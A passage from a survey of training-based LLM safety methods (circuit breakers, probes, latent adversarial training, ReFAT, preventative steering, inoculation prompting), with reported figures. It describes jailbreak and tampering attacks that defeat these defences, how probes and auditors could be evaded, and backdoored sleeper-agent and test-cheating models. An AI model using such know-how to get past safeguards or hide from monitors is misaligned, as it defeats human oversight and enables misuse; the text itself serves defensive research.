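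Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and 77.1% is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, which mostly reported refusals. The exact figure may depend on how they set up the model. But some garbling is to be expected, because the loss doesn't specify what should replace the harmful answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish, and describes this as a serious limitation for applications that need a clear refusal. A user who gets nonsense can't tell whether the request was unacceptable or the software has failed.

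### Later attacks

The strongest early criticism concerned attackers who can run the model themselves and feed it arbitrary numbers in place of text. Schwinn and Geisler showed in 2024 that such attacks get around defences like circuit breakers, as Wertheizer and colleagues note. With no limit on the numbers, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests. It worked just as well on several ordinary open models, so the weakness was not specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler considered the threat unrealistic for closed models, whose users can only send text or images, but it is realistic for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

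Text-only attacks are more relevant to commercial chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted such an attack to circuit breakers and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. They also broke eleven other defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They used a lot of computing power because they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it would take.

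They blame the failure on training against a fixed set of known attacks. That explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text, not on attacks. The result still refutes any claim that rerouting makes a model unable to produce harmful answers. It doesn't show that the defence is worthless, since the defence may still make attacks take more effort. A participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* made this argument about an earlier attack, saying that it would be a very strong result if attackers needed four times as many attempts.

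Attacks that aren't adapted to circuit breakers still rarely work. In 2026, Wertheizer and colleagues tried 1,900 attack prompts optimized on other models. With circuit breakers, none worked on Llama 3 and 1% worked on Mistral. The garbled answers make this result less impressive, because a model that often writes nonsense will also fail to help an attacker.

Multi-turn conversations are another weak point, and Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn ones. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes one multi-turn attack as highly effective even against circuit breakers. Lu and colleagues reduced the success rate of a different multi-turn attack on Llama 3 to 16.5%, compared with 58.5% for the original model, by adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit-breaker training set. However,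 these were the same models that refused many harmless prompts.

Fine-tuning can remove the protection altogether. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, studied how to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text with the relevant biology filtered out, and compared filtering with circuit breakers as the leading alternative. The two methods worked about equally well at first. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

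Rerouting evidently hides knowledge that remains in the weights, and even harmless training can make it accessible again. This matters for open models, which people routinely fine-tune. A company that fine-tunes its own model after adding circuit breakers would also have to check that they still work.

O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless found circuit breakers useful alongside filtering. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breakers largely failed to use the passage, because the topic itself disrupted their processing. Combining the two defences gave the best protection overall, though no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

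### Halting a model with a probe instead

Whether circuit breakers justify an exception to the norm depends on how much they add to methods that follow it. Zou and colleagues tested one such method, harmfulness probing, in the same 2024 paper. They trained probes to distinguish activations on the circuit-breaker set from activations on the retain set, without changing the language model's weights. A probe then classified the activations at every token of the model's answer. If it flagged a single token, the system stopped the answer and showed a refusal message.

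They tried a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a small neural network with two hidden layers. To compare the probes fairly with the rerouted model, they set each probe's threshold to block about as many WildChat requests as that model refused. The table shows attack success in the five settings they tested.

| Setting | Mistral: MLP probe | Mistral: rerouting | Llama 3: MLP probe | Llama 3: rerouting |
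|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Attacks written by people | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Attacks written by a language model | 26.2% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Text optimized by an algorithm | 14.6% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Numbers in place of text | 13.0% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 14.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Without either defence, the averages were 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama 3. The MLP probe therefore achieved about 96% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3. Even the linear probe brought the averages down to 19.0% and 9.0%. Reading the activations, without training on them, thus gave most of the benefit. Rerouting still did better on Llama 3, where more than twice as many attacks got past the MLP probe as got past rerouting.

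The comparison favours the probes because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them, as Zou and colleagues point out. The attacks that used a model's internals could at least take the effects of rerouting into account, because rerouting is part of the weights. An attacker who knew about a probe could look for harmful answers that it fails to flag, and the figures don't measure how often this would work. They show only that a probe can recognize most harmful answers when the attack is aimed at the language model alone.

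Determined attackers can defeat rerouting too. Nasr and colleagues also attacked four detectors that read text, using the detectors' confidence scores to guide the search. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. A developer who runs a probe on its own servers can keep those scores private, though attackers would still see which answers it blocks. Nasr and colleagues didn't test probes that read activations, so we don't know whether rerouting would still outperform probes when attackers adapt to both defences.

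The 2024 comparison also matched false alarms on WildChat, where rerouting seems to cause few refusals of harmless prompts, rather than on prompts like those in OR-Bench, where it seems to cause many. The probes learned from the same two sets of text as the rerouted model and may well make the same mistakes on harmless questions about drugs or weapons. If they make fewer, the comparison understates their value. A developer can also adjust a probe's threshold in seconds, but must retrain a rerouted model to change how readily it refuses.

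For open models, circuit breakers have an advantage over probes because they are built into the weights, while anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the probe. But this advantage lasts only until someone fine-tunes the model, and O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless text is enough to remove it.

A developer can also add a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has fired, as Zou and colleagues suggest, so that the system can stop the answer and explain why. This would spare users the gibberish, but the system would rely on a probe as well as on changed weights.

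There is little public evidence that companies use rerouting in the models they deploy. The best-documented example is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. In the 2024 tests, attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, but a participant in the *Breaking Circuit Breakers* discussion reported that someone had jailbroken it in three hours. Gray Swan's *Systems online* presents Cygnet as an example of a model tuned for maximal safety. For systems in everyday use, Gray Swan offers Cygnal, which classifies and blocks adversarial inputs and unsafe outputs, so it is closer to a probe that halts an answer than to rerouting.

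## How does latent adversarial training work, and what does it achieve?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave as intended when something disturbs its activations. Unlike circuit breakers, it does not specify what should happen to the activations themselves on harmful text. It grew out of ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them. Searching through text is slow and misses failures that only rare inputs trigger, so in LAT developers search through activations instead.

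Researchers had used the method on image classifiers since at least 2018, and *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed it as a defence against deceptive models. Such a model might behave well unless its input contains the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve, so no tester could write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. But the solution must change the model's activations in some way, and an adversary with access to the activations can make that change directly. Jermyn compares the result to intrusive thoughts, which training then teaches the model not to act on.

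### Two players, two objectives

Latent adversarial training (LAT) treats the model as two parts, split at some layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds a vector δ to the activations, and the length of δ is limited to ε because an adversary with no limit would always win. It would also win too easily near the last layer, where it could write in the tokens of a forbidden word directly, as Jermyn pointed out. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which develops a more efficient version of LAT, also recommends avoiding very late layers.

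Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted form:

minimize over the weights: Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here y is the output the developer wants, L is the loss, and the sum runs over the training examples. The inner maximization chooses δ to raise the loss as far as the limit allows, and the outer minimization changes the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training on inputs has the same formula with g(f(x + δ)) in place of g(f(x) + δ).

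Casper and colleagues wanted to make models robust to failures that nobody had foreseen, rather than to stop attackers who can edit activations. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, which makes the adversary stronger than any real user. This can expose failures that a text search would miss, but some of the training covers states the model will never be in.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form, in which the adversary aims for a particular bad output ỹ:

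δ* = the δ with |δ| ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

minimize over the weights: Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

An untargeted adversary succeeds if it makes a refusal unlikely, even if the model then writes nonsense, while a targeted one has to make the model comply. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. But targeted training requires examples of the bad outputs, so the developer has to know roughly what the failure looks like.

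### One training step

In a toy model, the activations have two entries. The second part of the model computes a compliance score s, which is 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second, minus 3. The model complies with probability 1/(1 + e^−s) and otherwise refuses. A request for bomb-making instructions produces the activation (1, 0.5), so s = 0.6 + 0.4 − 3 = −2 and the model complies 12% of the time.

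Suppose ε is 3. The score rises fastest along (0.6, 0.8), so the adversary chooses δ = (1.8, 2.4). The activation becomes (2.8, 2.9), the score rises to 1, and the model complies 73% of the time. The loss for a refusal, −log P(refusal), is 0.13 without the perturbation and 1.31 with it, so LAT corrects the model much more than ordinary refusal training would here. If repeated updates lower the constant in the score from −3 to −5, the model complies only 27% of the time under the same perturbation.

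In Sheshadri and colleagues' version for jailbreaks, each example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. A step goes as follows:

1. The adversary places a perturbation at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. It perturbs only the tokens of the request, because the two players work with different answers.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the perturbations to lower the attack loss, −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal)). After each adjustment, the algorithm shrinks any perturbation that is longer than ε.
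3. The perturbations stay fixed while the weights change to lower the defence loss, which is the same expression with the two answers swapped.
4. A further loss term, computed without perturbations, preserves the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, this term penalizes departures from the original model's predictions.

The perturbations exist only during training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, trained its LAT baseline for 500 steps, adjusting each perturbation 16 times and limiting its length to 6.0.

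### Resistance to jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B against several attacks. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The GCG and AutoPrompt algorithms search for strings of tokens to add to the prompt. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and they combined it with GCG.

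| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

The PAIR row slightly overstates LAT's benefit, because refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR than it was originally. The last column also includes embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors representing the input tokens before the first layer processes them. On Llama 2, where the researchers tested that method without LAT, it cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT improved the average further, but attack success rates were already low.

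The case for LAT was stronger on computational efficiency. R2D2, an earlier defence, runs GCG throughout training and trains the model on the attacks it finds. Measured in passes through the model, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training alone, while refusal training with LAT took 9 times as much. On Llama 2, LAT still matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. But the researchers could jailbreak their own Llama 3 model by hand, by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails for a school course and then asking how to make one.

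Later tests found a larger gap of this kind. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, to write prompts that would fit the beginning of a harmful answer. These prompts read like ordinary language and succeeded against the LAT version of Llama 3 on 94% of harmful tasks, compared with 98% for the original. The LAT version had resisted GCG (9% success), PAIR (15%) and an attack that tries many random variations of a request (0%, compared with 99% for the original).

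Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training thoroughly covers inputs close to each training prompt but uses too few prompts to cover the language as a whole. When they trained on 1,600 prompts written by a diffusion model and also perturbed the embeddings, the success rate of attacks using such prompts fell to 32%. This test favours the method because the training prompts came from the same kind of attack. But when they trained on the prompts without perturbations, the random variations still succeeded 88% of the time, so adding prompts and perturbing embeddings seem to fix different weaknesses.

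Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that a targeted adversary is too narrow, because it keeps producing the same sort of plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. Their adversary has no target answer. It learns many perturbations at an early layer, records the average shift each one causes at a later layer, and maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts. This norm is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have a nuclear norm of 7, but (3, 0) and (4, 0) have a nuclear norm of only 5 because they point in the same direction.

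Targeted LAT barely helped Llama 3 against attacks that disguise a request as a coding task. It lowered the average harmfulness score (0 to 100) from 22.3 to 19.2, while the new method lowered it to 8.3. In a separate experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 64 dissimilar perturbations worked as well as all 512, so the variety of perturbations seems to matter more than their number.

The side effects look worse in these tests than in Sheshadri and colleagues' original one, where their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, based on a search for stock refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues found that targeted LAT raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 10% to 38%, about the same increase as circuit breakers caused in other tests. Their own method raised it to 20%. Hu and colleagues report that compliance fell from 66% to 44% on XSTest, a similar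 set of prompts.

### Removing the refusal direction instead of searching

Most of LAT's computation goes to the inner search. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with a fixed procedure, ReFAT, based on an interpretability finding. Subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Yu and colleagues found that four different jailbreaks all push activations the opposite way along this direction. When they restored the activations' usual value along it during an attack, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates a jailbreak and takes little computation.

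ReFAT removes the direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 2), their dot product is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along the direction. ReFAT does this in every layer for a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the activations change as the weights do. A step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass on average, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

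On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded less often against ReFAT than against LAT (11.5% against 20.7%), but GCG succeeded more often (13.3% against 9.1%). Yu and colleagues tested the LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Their 20.7% for PAIR is far higher than the 3.3% in the original paper, though the requests and automated judges were different. Yu and colleagues also found no loss of compliance on XSTest. They must have scored it differently from Hu and colleagues, since even the original Llama 3 scored 97% in one test and 66% in the other.

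When an attacker removed the refusal direction while the model was running, the original Llama 3 complied with 53% of harmful requests, the LAT model with 45%, and the ReFAT model with 10%. The ReFAT model's low rate is expected, because it was trained on exactly this perturbation. The LAT model was trained to withstand a range of perturbations, but very little of that robustness carried over to this new one.

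### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A backdoor, or trojan, makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Backdoors are a security problem because someone can plant one by tampering with training data. They also serve as a stand-in for misalignment, because a deceptive system might likewise wait to misbehave until it sees a sign that it is no longer being tested. As Sheshadri and colleagues note, Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent" that turned harmful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

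Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five models, without using the triggers. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without LAT. A separate reward model scored the answers for safety. In four of the models, the scores with the trigger present started between −12.9 and −4.6. Preference training alone raised them to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding LAT raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, while LAT combined with guesses at the trigger raised the score to 2.4. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

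The researchers overstate their result when they describe LAT as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew that the backdoors produced harmful text and had examples of such text to use as targets. A developer worried about hidden goals may have no such examples. The untargeted form doesn't need them, but its results are mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned it on clean data. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training did with one dataset, but worse with another. In some runs, both methods left the trojans more entrenched than before.

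Jermyn also expected the method to fail once a model had become robustly deceptive, and wanted developers to use it from the start of training, but the experiments on language models all apply it afterwards. One recent variant targets something closer to misalignment. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model to agree with undesirable statements about its personality, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

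Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. It is mainly a defence against misuse, but removing knowledge of how to break into computer systems, for example, would also make a misaligned model less dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to gradient ascent, a method that trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the original model (Zephyr 7B) scored 62.5%. Gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%.

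Retraining easily restored the knowledge. After up to 20 updates on the same two examples, the scores were 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the methods tested, this retraining closed 75% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 60% with it. LAT evidently makes knowledge harder to recover but leaves much of it in the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that representation rerouting scored best among eight unlearning methods, one of which included LAT. The methods can also work together. The model that O'Brien and colleagues list as the most resistant to tampering combines filtered training data, circuit breakers and LAT.

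### Does LAT break the norm?

LAT counts as training on internals under Nanda's broad definition, but because its loss depends only on outputs, it doesn't clearly count under Byrnes's. The more important question is whether LAT makes later readings of the model's internals unreliable, and researchers disagree about that.

In the comments on Jermyn's post, a reader called Jozdien asked why the training wouldn't push a model's internals to become "more encrypted", since an adversary can't exploit what it can't find. Casper replied that it generally wouldn't, because a model would have to know its own activations and be able to manipulate them to actively hide its internals, which is very hard.

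That answers only part of the question, because gradient descent favours any weights that make the adversary fail, even without help from the model. In the toy model, suppose training doubles every activation and halves the weights that read them, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.4). The model still answers every prompt exactly as before, but a perturbation of length 3 now raises the compliance score by only 1.5, and the adversary's success rate drops from 73% to 38%. A probe trained before this change would read activations twice as large as those it was trained on.

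LAT must do more than this, because a change that leaves every answer the same couldn't have reduced the success of GCG or PAIR. But the example shows that failed latent attacks are weak evidence of a safer model. Also, if a weak adversary finds only the most accessible harmful circuits, training removes those and leaves in place any that are slightly harder to find, much as a probe penalty doesn't penalize cheating that the probe misses.

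Adversarial training on inputs doesn't act on activations directly, but it changes them too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found in a small open model that the wording of the refusals used in training helps shape the refusal direction. Varying how those refusals begin can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove, even without an adversary. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how LAT also changes the way models represent refusal. If changing the activations that detectors read were enough to break the norm, refusal training would break it too.

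There is still a difference of degree, because an adversary that works through text can reach only the activations that some text produces, while LAT's adversary can use any activation within the limit, at the layers where auditors place their probes. Embedding-space training lies in between, and it protects against jailbreaks about as well as LAT. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the attack success rates after embedding-space training and LAT were 4% and 9% for GCG, 13% and 15% for PAIR, and 88% and 94% for the diffusion-written prompts. A developer who only wants resistance to jailbreaks therefore loses little protection by perturbing only the embeddings.

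Auditors can perturb a model's activations to find out whether it retains abilities it doesn't normally show, and *Model Tampering Attacks* includes such perturbations among its evaluations. LAT trains the model against this kind of perturbation, so the test is no longer held out, and passing it is weaker evidence that the abilities are gone. The narrow version of the norm would still allow LAT if the auditor has other tools that don't fail in the same way.

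ReFAT comes closer to breaching the norm because the refusal direction is itself a detector of harmful requests. The training teaches the model to refuse when the signal along that direction is missing, though the loss doesn't reward a weak signal. An auditor could no longer assume that a model without the usual signal is about to comply, or that steering along the direction will affect its behaviour as it did before.

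## How does preventative steering work, and what does it prevent?

Preventative steering is meant to keep fine-tuning from giving a model a bad trait along with the skill the developer wanted, whereas circuit breakers and LAT mostly defend a model against people who try to misuse it. The bad trait may be obvious in the training data, or it may go well beyond the data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that learned to write insecure code and then suggested self-harm in answer to an everyday question.

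Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's post of the same title. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues studied how the method works, mainly with the trait "evil" and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model.

### From a persona vector to a training run

Grant and colleagues computed the "evil" vector with Chen and Arditi's procedure:

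1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant" and once with "You are a helpful assistant".
2. A second language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer they kept, and take the difference between the evil and helpful means.

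During fine-tuning, they add the vector v to the activation h at the output of layer 20, at every token:

steered activation = h + εv

The number ε sets the strength of the steering. If h is (1.0, 2.0, 0.5), v is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and ε is 2, the steered activation is (2.2, 2.0, 2.1). The later layers compute their output from this activation, so the loss and its gradient depend on it. Training changes the weights while v stays fixed. After training, the developer stops adding εv, so users get the model without steering. One run on 4,681 examples took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

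The procedure fails if the model never shows the trait. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, gave no evil answers in 1,000 attempts, because it nearly always refused. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it gave no protection. Grant and colleagues got a working vector by recording Qwen3-4B's activations on evil text that another model had written.

### Why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it

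A toy model with a single number shows the idea. Let a be the position of the model's own activation along the "evil" direction. It starts at 0, and the model fits the training data best at 4. If steering adds s, the loss is

loss = ½(a + s − 4)²

Gradient descent then pushes a in proportion to 4 − a − s, and stops when this reaches zero.

| Amount added (s) | Loss at the start | Push on a at the start | Value of a after training |
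|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 9 | 12.5 | −5 | −5 |

If fitting the training data requires 4 units of a trait, a model trained without steering learns all 4. If the steering vector adds 3 during training, the model only has to learn the remaining 1, which is all it keeps when the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds 4, the model has nothing left to learn. People often describe this as "explaining away" the trait in the data.

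Larger amounts of steering make the steered model more evil than the data, so training pushes the model's own activation the other way. The loss also starts to rise again, and at s = 9 it is higher than with no steering.

Grant and colleagues found the same pattern in the real model. The average loss on evil text was 3.70 without steering and lowest at ε = 0.75. At ε = 2 it rose to 3.97, yet the protection kept improving well beyond that point. Explaining away therefore can't fully account for how steering works at the intensities that protect best. A higher loss alone doesn't protect a model either, since a random vector of the same length raised the loss to 3.94 and prevented almost nothing.

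### How much it prevents

The evil training data had a severe version and a milder one. For a question about how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the response in the severe version recommends gaslighting and isolating them, while the response in the milder version suggests exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities. After training, each model answered each of 20 open-ended questions ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

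Steering at ε = 2 lowered the average score from 91.7 without a defence to 33.3 on the heavy data, and from 34.3 to 1.3 on the milder data. The heavily trained model was still far from safe, since 30% of its answers scored 50 or more. Increasing the intensity lowered the score on heavy data from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

More intense steering has a drawback, however. To measure it, Grant and colleagues capitalized every letter of the answers in the heavy data, so that the data taught a harmless habit along with the harmful one. An ideal defence would block the harmful habit and still let the model learn to write in capitals.

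| Steering intensity | "Evil" score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At ε = 1, the model learns nearly all of the capitals habit and most of the evil trait. By ε = 3, it learns little of either. No setting in between blocks the trait and keeps the habit intact, so a developer who wants near-complete protection should expect to lose other things that the same examples teach. Far higher intensities make the model incoherent. At ε = 100, it answered a question about resolving conflicts with a jumble of programming terms.

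The protection also varies between traits and models. Steering completely blocked pirate-style speech, but it lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, even at ε = 9. With intensities chosen to limit the reduction in capital-letter writing, the "evil" score fell from 90.9 to 55.8 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 92.6 to 62.5 on a larger Qwen model.

Kaczér and colleagues got stronger results in an independent test of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and then asked it unrelated questions. Steering reduced the share of misaligned answers by 96.6% on average. With the medical data, the share fell from 19.75% to 0.17%. The steered models also gave fewer incoherent answers than those trained without steering.

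Steering also made the models worse at learning the narrow task. The share of harmful answers fell from 52% to 30% on medical questions and from 23% to 4% on legal questions. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models for their own purposes. A developer who never wanted the harmful medical advice would see the reduction as a benefit. Steering didn't impair learning on harmless tasks such as answering questions in Faroese, where the steered model scored 48.8%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

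Preventative steering interfered with reinforcement learning in a small experiment on school mathematics problems. Without steering, training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added at an intensity of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at an intensity of 5 it fell to 38%. The vector presumably worsens the answers that the model writes and learns from. The experiment covered only one model and one task, but the result is a serious concern because developers do much of their later training with reinforcement learning.

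### The gradient along the trait direction

In the toy model, steering turns the push on a from positive to negative. Grant and colleagues looked for the same change in the real model by measuring

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Here ∂L/∂h is the slope of the loss L with respect to the activation at layer 20, so moving the activation in the direction −∂L/∂h would lower the loss fastest. A positive C means training amplifies the trait, and a negative C means training weakens it. C was averaged over the tokens of 200 training examples.

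Before training on the heavy data, C was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it. Both numbers are small because activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient is unrelated to evil. By comparison, the average along a random direction was close to zero. Adding a random vector created a negative push along that vector's own direction, where there had been no positive push to reverse, but it did not reverse the push towards evil. This is consistent with its failure to protect the model.

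To find out whether the sign of this push matters, they changed the component of the gradient along the "evil" direction at every layer. In separate runs of one pass through the data, they forced it to attenuate the trait, forced it to amplify the trait, or removed the component. The table gives the resulting "evil" scores.

| Gradient along the "evil" direction | No defence | Preventative steering |
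|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 |
| Forced to attenuate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Forced to amplify | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 |

Forcing the sign of the push either way largely determined whether the model learned the trait. Forced amplification made a model evil even when it trained on harmless answers, though it also made much of the model's writing incoherent. The direction of the push is therefore a cause of learning the trait.

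The last row shows why this is only part of the explanation. In the toy model, nothing is learned when the push is zero, but removing the push from the real undefended model left it almost as evil as before, so it must be able to learn the trait through changes in other directions. If steering worked only by reversing this push, removing the push would also have brought the steered model back to about 90. It reached only 43.2, so about 70% of the protection remained and must come from something else. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 8% of steering's effect on the gradient, measured by squared size, lies along the "evil" vector.

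The measurement is still useful because it takes little computation and can be made before training. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would give some protection against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would give little against evil. It also predicted that steering would fail against hallucination on Qwen3-4B, where the score only fell from 99.2 to 98.5. But a favourable measurement doesn't guarantee protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector strongly reversed the push but barely protected the model.

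### Learning new facts without hallucinating more

Preventative steering looks better when the training data are good and the bad trait is a by-product. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested such a case in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. A true fact that a language model has never seen resembles a made-up one, because the model would have assigned both a low probability before training. Training on new facts might therefore teach the model to make claims even when its confidence in them is low.

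They collected 1,000 facts about events after the model's training data ended, turned each into 20 short question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. Then they asked the model about each fact in new words. They compared preventative steering with steering at inference, which subtracts the hallucination vector whenever the fine-tuned model answers a question. For both methods, they used the intensity that brought hallucination back to its level before fine-tuning.

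| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at inference | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering at inference probably suppresses the new facts for the same reason it suppresses made-up ones. It also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, while preventative steering left that score intact. With preventative steering, the drop from 93% to 79% means the model got about 140 more of the 1,000 facts wrong, though the post calls the method's side effects minor.

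Grant and colleagues' hallucination vector had a much smaller effect than the vectors in the follow-up. At least two differences between the experiments might explain this. The follow-up added vectors at every layer instead of one, and it trained on true statements, whereas Grant and colleagues trained on answers chosen for being full of hallucinations.

Developers often won't know whether a dataset teaches a bad trait, so the follow-up also tried steering on data that didn't teach one. On ordinary medical answers, and on answers the model had written itself, steering left evil at zero, lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their usual levels to about zero, and hardly changed the MMLU score. This suggests that developers could use steering as a precaution. But MMLU measures knowledge the model already had, so it would miss a failure to learn something new, which is the kind of loss seen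 with the capital letters.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted trait in words instead of with a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming solutions that cheat their tests, and added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt. When tested without the instruction, the trained models mostly wrote honest solutions. As with steering, the explanation is that training changes the weights less if the prompt already makes the model cheat. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better. Wichers and colleagues regard preventative steering as a variant of their method.

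Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with prompting at settings where both reduced the model's learning of capital letters by about the same amount. For prompting, they drew one of three "evil" prompts at random for each example. The two methods protected about equally well, with scores of 31.6 on the heavy data and 2.0 on the milder data. Always using the same prompt lowered the score on the heavy data to 1.7, but the model then learned almost none of the capital-letter writing.

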